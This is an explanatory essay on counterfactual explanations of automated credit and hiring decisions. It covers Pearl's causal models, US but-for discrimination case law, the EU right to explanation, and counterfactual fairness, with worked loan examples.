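# Counterfactual explanations of algorithmic decisions and the problem of implausible variable combinations

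## Automated decisions, counterfactual questions and causal models

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Banks, employers and universities use computer models to make or prepare decisions about people, and those who are turned down often have counterfactual questions about the decision. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) gives the example of Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000 a year. An algorithm refuses her mortgage application. Nora may ask whether the bank would have accepted her if she had been of another race. She may also ask what would have had to be different for the bank to accept her, and the answer might be that an income of $60,000 would have been enough.

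Nora's question about her race is an attribute counterfactual, in which she specifies a change and asks what the outcome would have been. When she asks what would have had to differ, she instead specifies the outcome, an approval, and wants someone to search for a change that leads to it. The result is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to a person's features would have changed the model's decision.

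Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactual explanations to account for automated decisions without describing how the model works internally. Their standard example is a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused because their income was £30,000 and would have lent at £45,000. They contrast their proposal with work by Matt Kusner and colleagues on counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same when the person is imagined with a different race or sex. Wachter and colleagues instead look for cases where the decision would change.

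The answer to an attribute counterfactual is a yes, a no or a probability, while a request for an explanation calls for a set of changes. There may be several such sets. For example, a higher income might have secured the loan, and so might a larger deposit. Sometimes the same statement answers both kinds of question. Kasirzadeh and Smart count the claim that Nora would have got the loan had she not been Latina among the possible counterfactual explanations, because a search through everything the model uses may turn up race.

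### Features, boundaries and proxies

A feature is one item of information about a person that a model uses, such as income or postcode. The model itself is a rule, usually fitted to records of past cases, that turns a list of features into a score or a decision. A very small one appears in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). It has two features, annual salary and bank balance, and it grants a loan when

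salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000 and gets nothing. The combinations of salary and balance that score exactly $225,000 form the decision boundary. With two features and a rule this simple the boundary is a straight line on a graph; with more features it is a surface, and in most real models a crooked one. The applicant is $25,000 short of it. A salary of $100,000 with the same balance would reach the line, and so would a balance of $30,000 with the same salary, because the rule counts each dollar in the bank five times.

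Researchers usually define the counterfactual explanation as the closest point that flips the model's prediction. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) defines it this way for a model M, a refused input x with M(x) = 0, and a distance measure d. The choice of d can affect which point is closest. For this applicant, the extra $5,000 in the bank is the smaller change in dollars or percentages, but the salary change could be smaller under a measure that divides each change by how widely the feature varies among applicants.

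A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics forbids certain decisions to depend. Even if it is deleted from the data, other features, called proxies, can still carry information about it. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address is often enough to predict a person's race with fairly high accuracy, and that vocabulary can reveal a good deal about upbringing or gender. Names can also be proxies. Loftus and colleagues mention a study of online advertising in which Google showed ads suggesting an arrest record when a person's name was more common among black people.

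### The most similar possible worlds

We cannot observe what would have happened to Nora if she were of another race, so it is not obvious what would make a claim about it true. Philosophers have two standard accounts. The older one, from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the core idea is that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. To judge what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we consider worlds much like ours in which it drops and ignore those in which it is also unbreakable. For Nora, we would consider the worlds in which she is not Latina and as little else as possible is different, and see whether the bank lends to her there.

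Stalnaker assumed that there is never more than one closest world, while Lewis allowed ties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If two worlds tie for closest, and Nora gets the loan in one but is refused in the other, then for Lewis it is false that the bank would have accepted her and also false that it would have refused her. Stalnaker's assumption rules out the tie, so one of the two statements must be true.

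On either account, adding a detail to the supposition can reverse the answer. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, it may be true that Nora would have got the loan with an income of $60,000, but false that she would have got it with that income and a recent default. In the nearest worlds where she earns that much, she has not recently defaulted.

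Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on which possible worlds count as closest to the actual one. Lewis at first relied on ordinary overall similarity, but in 1975 Kit Fine gave a counterexample. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world ruined by war is far less like ours than one in which Nixon presses the button, a short circuit stops the missiles and life goes on. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. The most important is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an additional small violation and produces only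 approximate similarity afterwards, so the world with the war is closer on this ranking.

### Pearl's structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts from mechanisms and does without a general notion of similarity. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes a structural causal model as having three parts: the variables that the model explains, such as salary and balance; background variables, which stand for all the influences on them that the model leaves unexplained; and an equation for each explained variable, which determines its value from the others and the background. The equations have a direction. If salary helps to produce savings, a change in salary changes savings, but a windfall in the savings account does not raise the salary.

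Pearl reads the words "had X been x" as an instruction to make a minimal change to this model by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations alone. The counterfactual, which Pearl writes Y<sub>x</sub>(u), is the value that Y takes in the altered model for a person with background factors u. Fine's case causes no trouble here, because pressing the button replaces one equation and doesn't disconnect the wires.

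A supposition of this kind differs from new information. Pearl illustrates this with the Kennedy assassination. Almost everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, because we still take Kennedy's death as a fact when we revise our view of Oswald. Few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have, because here we imagine history without Oswald's shot and leave open whether Kennedy dies. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that an applicant earns more than the form stated may infer other facts, such as a longer career. An officer who supposes that the applicant had earned more changes the salary and whatever the salary affects.

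The computation takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. The applicant with $75,000 in salary and $25,000 in the bank can serve again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that savings arise according to

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U is everything else that bears on the person's savings, such as thrift or a gift from a relative. Would the bank have lent if the salary had been $85,000?

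Abduction means working out the background factors from what actually happened. The salary accounts for 0.3 × $75,000, or $22,500, of the balance, so for this person U must be $2,500. Action means setting the salary to $85,000, whatever had determined it before, and keeping U the same. Prediction means recomputing the rest. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the bank's rule gives $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly enough for the bank to lend.

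In Pearl's temporal metaphor, abduction explains the past in light of the evidence, action bends the course of history as little as possible, and prediction works out the future from there. Often the evidence does not determine the background factors exactly. Abduction then updates the initial probabilities of their possible values, P(u), to probabilities given the evidence e, P(u | e), and the final answer is also a probability.

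Abduction makes the answer specific to this applicant. Suppose U averages zero across the population. If an intervention gave everyone a salary of $85,000, the average balance would be $25,500 and the average score $212,500, which would lead to a refusal. The applicant in the example scores higher because of the extra $2,500 in their balance, which can be inferred only from the actual balance. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues more generally that predicting how a change will affect a particular person requires counterfactual reasoning, and that knowing how interventions affect a population is generally not enough. Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions likewise places counterfactuals above interventions, and interventions above observations. Loftus and colleagues accordingly represent a person at a given moment by one setting of the background variables, which they hold fixed while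 comparing the results of different interventions.

Kasirzadeh and Smart identify three steps that the two accounts share: deciding which facts to keep fixed, varying the supposed condition, and determining how this affects the outcome. They add that work on counterfactual explanations has mostly drawn on possible worlds, while work on fairness has mostly used causal models.

### Facts about the model and facts about the world

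A clerk at the bank could also test a salary of $85,000 by typing it over the old one in the applicant's file, leaving the balance at $25,000 and running the model again. The score would be $85,000 + $125,000 = $210,000, and the output would be a refusal, whereas Pearl's three steps gave an approval for the same salary. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The clerk's calculation shows what the model outputs for altered inputs, while the three steps show what would have happened to the person, provided that the equation for savings is right.

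*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) formalizes this separation. It uses one set of symbols for a person's true features and another for the algorithm's inputs. In ordinary use the inputs copy the true features, but an analyst can break that link and enter any values. The only causal knowledge needed to learn how the algorithm responds is that its inputs cause its output, so it doesn't matter how salary and savings affect each other in the world.

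As Wachter and colleagues define them, counterfactual explanations are facts about the model. They state what the score would be if some variables had different values and all the others stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues based this definition on statements from the theory of knowledge of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p". In one of their examples, S thinks someone is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, since S would give it up on learning that the person had a different sign, even if star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Likewise, an explanation of a credit score can be entirely accurate about the score even if the feature it names has no causal link to repayment.

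The two kinds of fact also need different evidence. Anyone who can run the model can check what it does with an altered input, but nobody can rerun a person's life. Pearl gives the example of patients who recovered after a treatment. No experiment can directly measure how many of them would have stayed ill without it, because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. A causal model fills this gap with assumptions that, as Loftus and colleagues stress, data cannot fully test. Two sets of equations may predict the same result for every experiment but have different implications for individuals. Suppose half the participants in a money-management course later get a loan, as do half of a comparison group. The course may make no difference to anybody, or it may get a loan for everyone who would have failed without it and lose one for everyone who would have succeeded. A randomised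 trial would show the same percentages in both cases.

Both of Nora's questions can be about the model or about the world. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) divides the request for an explanation into "why was I rejected?" and "what can I do in order to get the loan in the future?" The second question concerns recourse, the steps a person can take to obtain a better decision from the same model. For the applicant with two features, the lowest salary that would have changed the decision is $100,000 if one edits only the salary in the file and leaves the balance alone. It is $85,000 if one asks what would have happened had the person earned more, because the higher salary would have added $3,000 to their savings. The two readings differ enough that some researchers, according to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), reserve the word "counterfactual" for the causal kind and would not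 apply it to the usual counterfactual explanations.

The attribute counterfactual can also be read as a question about the model or about the world. An attribute flip answers the question about the model by changing the entry for race, keeping every other feature the same and running the model again. If the model has no entry for race, the output cannot change. Answering the question about the world requires a view on what else would have been different for Nora, perhaps her address or her income, and therefore what application the bank would have received.

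## Why people ask what a different race or sex would have changed

### The but-for test in American courts

Nora's question about her race is close to the one American judges ask when a worker claims discrimination. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), Cathy Carson, who is white, claimed that Bethlehem Steel had dismissed her during her probationary period because of her race. The supervisor who dismissed her and the employee who replaced her were also white. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the replacement's race could not settle the matter. The court said the "central question" is whether the company "would have taken the same action had the employee been of a different race", or a different age, sex or religion, "and everything else had remained the same".

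The judgment illustrates this with an imaginary employer that ranks its staff every year. The employer keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter, and white workers only if they rank in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses the job, but a white worker with the same ranking would have kept it, so race made the difference. This remains true even if the employer then hires another black worker.

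Under the but-for test in law, a court considers whether the outcome would have occurred without the suspected cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the test to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Clayton County had fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that courts applying the test should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

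Gorsuch imagined an employer with two employees who are both attracted to men. The employer sees them as alike in every way that matters, except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men but keeps the woman, the man would have kept his job if he had been a woman. His sex is a but-for cause of the firing, so the employer has broken the law.

An outcome can have several but-for causes. A collision may happen because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, when either driving properly would have prevented it. Similarly, an employer who fires women for supporting the Yankees, but tolerates male fans, cannot escape liability by pointing to the women's support for the team. Since 1991, workers have also been able to win a Title VII case by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even when it was not a but-for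 cause.

Three months before *Bostock*, the Supreme Court applied the but-for test to contracts in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). The case concerned an 1866 statute guaranteeing everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The entrepreneur Byron Allen, who is black, had tried for years to persuade the cable company Comcast to carry channels from his firm, Entertainment Studios. Comcast cited weak demand, limited bandwidth and a preference for news and sport, but Allen's firm alleged that these were pretexts. An appeals court let the claim proceed because race had plausibly played "some role" in the refusal. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Gorsuch reasoned that a promise of the same right as white citizens raises the counterfactual question "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white?"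 A plaintiff must allege from the start, and eventually prove, that the outcome would have been different.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg accepted the test but objected to Comcast's argument that the statute covers only the final decision whether to make a contract. On that view, she wrote, a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference letter and black borrowers for five. A black borrower who supplied all five would get the loan, as a white borrower would have, so a but-for test applied only to the final decision would not detect the unequal treatment. The majority did not decide whether the statute also covers the process leading to that decision. Automated systems can raise the same problem, for instance if a bank's software sends some applicants for extra checks before approving them.

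The but-for test defines what a plaintiff must prove, but the plaintiff still needs evidence. Carson lost her case. Bethlehem Steel described her as a mediocre employee who could not get along with her co-workers. She replied that a black co-worker was more to blame and should have been let go instead. The judges said their job was to decide whether race was the real reason, not whether the company had chosen well, and they found too little evidence to justify a trial.

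When a model makes the decision, flipping an attribute makes this hard legal question look easy. The flip leaves every other entry in the file unchanged, which seems to match the wording of *Carson*, but the match depends on what "everything else" includes. Gorsuch's two employees are both attracted to men, but they differ in sexual orientation because the man is gay and the woman is not. If we kept orientation the same instead, we would compare the man with a lesbian colleague, and an employer who dismisses all gay staff would dismiss her too. The majority replied that such an employer has discriminated against both of them.

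The but-for test also does not cover all of discrimination law. *Bostock* concerned disparate treatment, in which an employer intentionally treats a person worse because of a protected attribute. Title VII also allows claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that does not mention race or sex excludes one group far more often than another. Much of the evidence in those cases is group statistics.

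### One person and the group average

Equal group statistics can hide unequal treatment of individuals. Suppose a lender receives applications from 200 women and 200 men, and half of each have degrees. The lender ranks the 100 people in each of these four groups by credit record, and people with the same rank have equally good records in all four. It approves the top 50 in each group of men, the top 70 women with degrees, and the top 30 women without. The approval rate is 50 per cent for both women and men. But the lender refused the 20 women without degrees ranked 31st to 50th, whom it would have approved if they had been men. It also approved the 20 women with degrees ranked 51st to 70th, whom it would have refused if they had been men.

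An overall comparison of women with men misses both effects, because they cancel out. Since the lender's rule uses sex, an attribute flip would find all 40 women at once. Separate statistics for people with and without degrees would also uncover the problem, but only if somebody thought to divide the applicants that way.

American courts do not accept this kind of balancing as a defence. The US Supreme Court noted in *Bostock* that Title VII repeatedly refers to "any individual". An employer who dismisses Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine may be treating women and men equally as groups, but has discriminated against each of them. The Court drew on *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), in which a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. The company argued that it tended to favour women overall,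 but the Court was not persuaded.

Accurate statistics did not help the employer in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) either. The department required women to pay more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average and so draw more from it. Nobody disputed the average, but any particular woman might pay the higher contributions and still die as early as a man. The policy failed what the Court called "the simple test" of whether a woman would have been treated the same regardless of her sex. By the same reasoning, a model that marks people down for their sex would fail even if sex helped it predict who repays.

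The question about one person also has a weakness, because the answer can be the same for everybody even when a rule works badly for one group. Suppose a second lender approves only people who have worked full time for ten years without a break. Changing the entry for sex from female to male would not change any decision. But if many more women than men have interrupted their careers to look after children, the lender turns away many more women. A regulator could detect this by comparing approval rates, but not by flipping attributes.

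Approval rates are also much easier to observe. A bank can count the women it approved, but saying what would have happened to a particular woman if she had been a man requires assumptions that counting can't confirm. Facts about other people therefore remain useful in court even when the legal question concerns an individual. The Seventh Circuit said in *Carson* that an employee's replacement by someone of a different race may help to raise an inference of discrimination, but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

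### Deleting race or sex from the data

If sex changes a model's decisions, developers can delete it from the data. Changing a person's recorded sex will then have no effect on the decision, but the model may still have access to proxies for sex. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence that sex no longer influences decisions.

A bank's model might have no entry for race but take 20 points off the score of anyone who lives in a certain district, where nine out of ten residents are black. Suppose a black applicant from that district misses the pass mark by 10 points. The bank can truthfully say that its model would have given a white resident of the same district the same score. The applicant may reply that, had they been white, they would probably have lived somewhere else and passed by 10 points. Counterfactual questions appeal to critics of deletion partly because they allow this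 reply. But the reply depends on a claim about why people live where they do, and the bank's model contains no information about that.

*Bostock* offers some support to people who suspect that a deleted attribute still affects decisions. The employers in the case argued that a company could refuse to hire gay or transgender applicants without ever learning their sex. The US Supreme Court answered that a rule that makes hiring depend on sex is unlawful even if the employer doesn't know any applicant's sex. The Court also gave no weight to what employers might call their policies. The department in *Manhart* could have called its rule an adjustment for life expectancy, and the company in *Phillips* could have said its policy was about motherhood.

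The law does not treat every proxy as if it were the protected attribute. The majority in *Bostock* described homosexuality and transgender status as "inextricably bound up with sex", and said that its decision did not depend on a vague relation to sex or on a disparate impact. Whether a man is gay depends by definition on his own sex and the sex of the people he is attracted to. A rule about a district is different, since a bank can write and apply it without referring to race. If the bank chose the district to keep out black borrowers, that intention could make the rule disparate treatment. If a computer picked the district because many residents had defaulted, the argument in *Bostock* does not by itself show that the bank has discriminated.

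### Answers that leave the model secret

Companies like counterfactuals because they mention only facts about the applicant. A company that gives one doesn't have to explain the internal state of a modern machine-learning system, which Wachter and colleagues observed may consist of millions of interconnected variables and is extremely hard to explain to a layperson. It also avoids revealing trade secrets or other people's data, and avoids helping applicants game the system.

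In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) list further advantages for business. A company can use as complicated a model as it likes, generate the explanations automatically, and appear to comply with the law in both the United States and Europe. But they argue that partial disclosure gives the company considerable power, because the company chooses what to tell the applicant. The applicant with $75,000 in salary and $25,000 in the bank, for example, could get the loan with either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. A bank that earns money from deposits might prefer to mention the balance, even if the applicant could more easily find a better-paid job.

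The bank could give both answers, but that would reveal its rule. Together they imply that an extra $25,000 in salary counts as much as an extra $5,000 in savings, so a dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. Anyone who knows that the model simply adds weighted features can then work out exactly which applicants it accepts. A model with a more irregular decision boundary would take many more answers to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect that enough varied explanations would eventually reveal it, and that companies would therefore be reluctant to provide them.

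If only the bank can run its secret model, an applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely on the bank to test whether a different race or sex would have changed the decision, and to report the result. A court or an independent auditor with access to the model could run the test instead, without revealing to the public how the model works.

### Three aims and the European right to an explanation

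Wachter and colleagues thought an explanation could help the person affected understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a better result from the current model in future. They wanted companies to provide counterfactual explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human was involved.

One statement can sometimes serve all three aims. Someone who hears that the bank would have lent at an income of £45,000 learns that income mattered and how much more they need. If they earn £46,000, they also learn that the bank has the wrong figure, which gives them a reason to contest the decision. But the statement is of little use if they suspect that the bank is biased, because a search for the smallest change may stop at income without testing a change of race.

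The third aim also requires more than an accurate statement about the model. Barocas and colleagues discuss a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough may move to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and be refused again. An applicant who stays and waits for a pay rise improves on both features and may need a smaller increase than the explanation indicated. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time either applicant reapplies.

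When Wachter and colleagues made their proposal in 2017, they held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since found one, in its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

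CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included her personal data (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, and the value assigned to her for each factor. To let CK check the result, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

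The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court said the right exists mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. These purposes match the first two of Wachter and colleagues' aims, but the Court did not add that an explanation must help people get a better result next time.

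In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the CJEU said that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. The CJEU was similarly cautious in its press release, which says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual explanation as adequate, but the judgment does not oblige every company to provide one and leaves room for other kinds of explanation.

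The Court also did not specify which data to vary, whether to vary one item or several, or whether other items should change along with them. It did refer to data that the company took into account. If Dun & Bradstreet used CK's sex, as the expert's list suggests, a change of sex is one of the variations she might be told about. A company that had deleted sex from its data could leave that variation out.

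The words "actually applied" also matter. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information suggesting that she was creditworthy, although the operator had rejected her based on the agency's assessment. The CJEU said that if the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one the agency reported to her, the agency must explain the difference. A counterfactual calculated from a simplified or substitute score would therefore not be enough, however easy it was to understand. The CJEU also limited the protection for trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's right of access.

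Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not mention counterfactuals. The right can apply even if a human made the final decision. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

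In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III apply to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III only from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review notes that those systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it is doubtful how much a refused borrower can demand under Article 86 before December 2027.

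### Principal reasons in American credit notices

American lenders had to explain refusals long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to send a refused applicant a notice with the specific reasons. Barocas and colleagues report that these notices usually give no more than four reasons. The sample form in the regulation includes phrases such as "length of employment", "no credit file" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one.

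Congress wanted the notices to educate consumers about where their credit was deficient, and some scholars have suggested that counterfactual explanations would do this well. But a notice can be much vaguer than a counterfactual. The official interpretation of Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how many more years would have been enough.

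The law does not precisely define a principal reason. The official interpretation, from 1985, suggests two methods of finding one. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score or over all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

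The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. The table shows this for the applicant with $75,000 in salary and $25,000 in the bank, using invented averages.

| | Points for salary | Points for balance | Applicant's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 75,000 | 125,000 | |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 110,000 | 115,000 | Salary, by 35,000 |
| Average of all applicants | 80,000 | 140,000 | Balance, by 15,000 |

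If the lender compares the applicant with those who just passed, the main reason is salary, and the applicant's balance is better than that group's average. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, the main reason is the balance. A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision boundary at 225,000 points rather than either average, so either feature could appear in it.

A principal reason can therefore be a poor guide to getting the loan. Suppose the notice names the balance, and the applicant saves until it reaches the average of $28,000. The new total is 75,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 215,000 points, and the bank refuses again. If the notice names the salary, and the applicant raises it to $110,000, the average among those who just passed, the bank approves the loan, but $100,000 would have been enough.

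Barocas and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should replace principal reasons with counterfactuals, because the two serve different purposes. A principal reason justifies the decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, even if the applicant cannot easily remedy it. A counterfactual gives practical guidance by identifying a small change that would have led to approval. An applicant with a serious default on record might hear only that a slightly larger deposit would have secured the loan, and never learn how heavily the default had counted. That applicant would know what to do next but would have no reason to check whether the default was recorded correctly.

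Neither kind of explanation is likely to answer Nora's question about her race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, so a lender that had done so would have to admit it in the notice. Nora can conclude very little about whether her race mattered from a notice that mentions only her income.

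## What to hold fixed when the protected attribute changes

When we suppose that one fact had been different, we have to decide which other facts would have stayed the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1947, using the example of a dry match that nobody has struck. Most people would say that if someone had struck it, it would have lit. They keep the fact that the match was dry and give up the fact that it didn't light. But one could instead keep the fact that it didn't light, and conclude that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that would still have been true if someone had struck the match. To apply this rule, however, we would have to answer one counterfactual question before we could answer another.

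The same problem arises with a protected attribute. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $50,000 a year, and that income, in thousands of dollars, follows the invented equation

income = 40 + 10A + U.

A is 0 for women and 1 for men, and U stands for everything else that affects a person's income, such as experience, hours and luck. A woman applies for a loan. She earns $45,000, so her U must be 5. The lender refuses her. Would it have approved her if she had been a man?

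Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose income is 45. Income in this example equals 40 + 10A + U, where A is the protected attribute (0 for her) and U is the combined effect of other factors (5 for her). Changing only A to 1 in her file leaves her income at 45, so the lender still refuses. Pearl's three-step method for computing counterfactuals keeps her U at 5 and recomputes her income as 40 + 10 + 5 = 55, so the lender approves. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, call the first change *ceteris paribus* (all else stays equal) and the second *mutatis mutandis* (whatever needs to change does so).

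The equation can avoid Goodman's circle because it specifies in advance which facts depend on which. But people still have to write the equation and decide whether the whole difference of 10 should count.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the recomputed comparison into a requirement for predictions. Let A be the protected attribute, X a person's other features, U the background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and attribute a,

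P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Both sides use the same facts about the person, x and a, as evidence about U. The left side is the probability of prediction y with the attribute as it is. The right side is the probability after setting the attribute to a′ and recomputing everything that depends on it. In the loan example the equation gives U exactly, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. The lender is certain to refuse the applicant as a woman and certain to approve her as a man, so its rule is not counterfactually fair.

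Kusner and colleagues proved that a prediction meets the requirement if it uses neither A nor any of its descendants. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a variable's descendants are all the others reachable from it by following arrows. Changing A cannot alter any variable outside this group, so a prediction based only on those variables cannot change either. In the example, income is a descendant of A, but U is not. A lender that approved everyone with a U of at least 5 would approve the applicant, and would also have approved her as a man earning $55,000.

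That lender would refuse a man who earns $52,000 because his U is only 2. Yet he earns $7,000 more than the woman it approves, and people repay loans from their actual earnings. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that do not match borrowers' chances of success. They reply that fairer lending could itself improve those chances over time, for instance by increasing the share of successful businesses that women own.

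Even a perfect forecast can violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose a prejudiced employer turns away a qualified person, who then has no wages and defaults on a loan. A lender could have predicted the default correctly. But if this person had belonged to another group, they would have got the job and repaid the loan, so the forecast would have been different, and the lender may not rely on it under counterfactual fairness.

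The result about non-descendants also depends on which attributes are protected. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not a descendant of it, so a model could use it freely if only the child's race were protected. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who protects race should protect the mother's race too.

A predictor can sometimes use a descendant of the protected attribute and still be fair. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In the simplest version, a preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone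 will overcharge that group. If it uses both X and A, an ordinary linear regression gives X − A, which equals U. The insurer therefore has to use race to be fair to individuals.

An attribute flip would lead to the opposite verdict, since it changes the driver's race but not the car, and the premium changes. The same thing happens with loans. A lender that approves everyone whose income minus 10A is at least 45 is counterfactually fair, because its rule is equivalent to "U of at least 5". But flipping A in the applicant's file lowers her score from 45 to 35. A court applying the "simple test" from *Manhart* might well object to a lender that deducts $10,000 from every man's income.

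Adding the attribute to a regression does not always work, either. Kusner and colleagues show that it fails when the attribute also affects the outcome, for instance when segregated housing places people of one race in neighbourhoods where heavier policing leads to more arrests.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, avoid working out new values for the descendants by running the model only on features that are not effects of the protected attribute. In their example, a model gives a married man with a doctorate, five years' experience and an income of 65,000 a 60 per cent chance of a loan. To test marital status, they change "married" to "divorced", drop his income and experience, which depend on marital status in their graph, and run the model again. The chance is still 60 per cent, so the model passes. This method requires much less causal knowledge,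 but it discards any information in a person's income beyond the effect of the attribute. It could not be used to test the lender in the example above, because income is the only feature that lender uses.

### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict a student's first-year grades from race, sex, undergraduate grades and score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both undergraduate grades and LSAT scores, so no observed feature was clearly a non-descendant of either, and they had to estimate background factors.

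One of their models, Fair K, assumes that every student has a level of knowledge, K, that is independent of race and sex, and that knowledge, race and sex all influence undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. The researchers estimated K for each student and predicted first-year grades from K alone. Another model, Fair Add, predicts undergraduate grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then uses only how much better or worse each student does than predicted. The income equation gives a U of 5 in the same way for a woman who earns 45 when the figure for women is 40.

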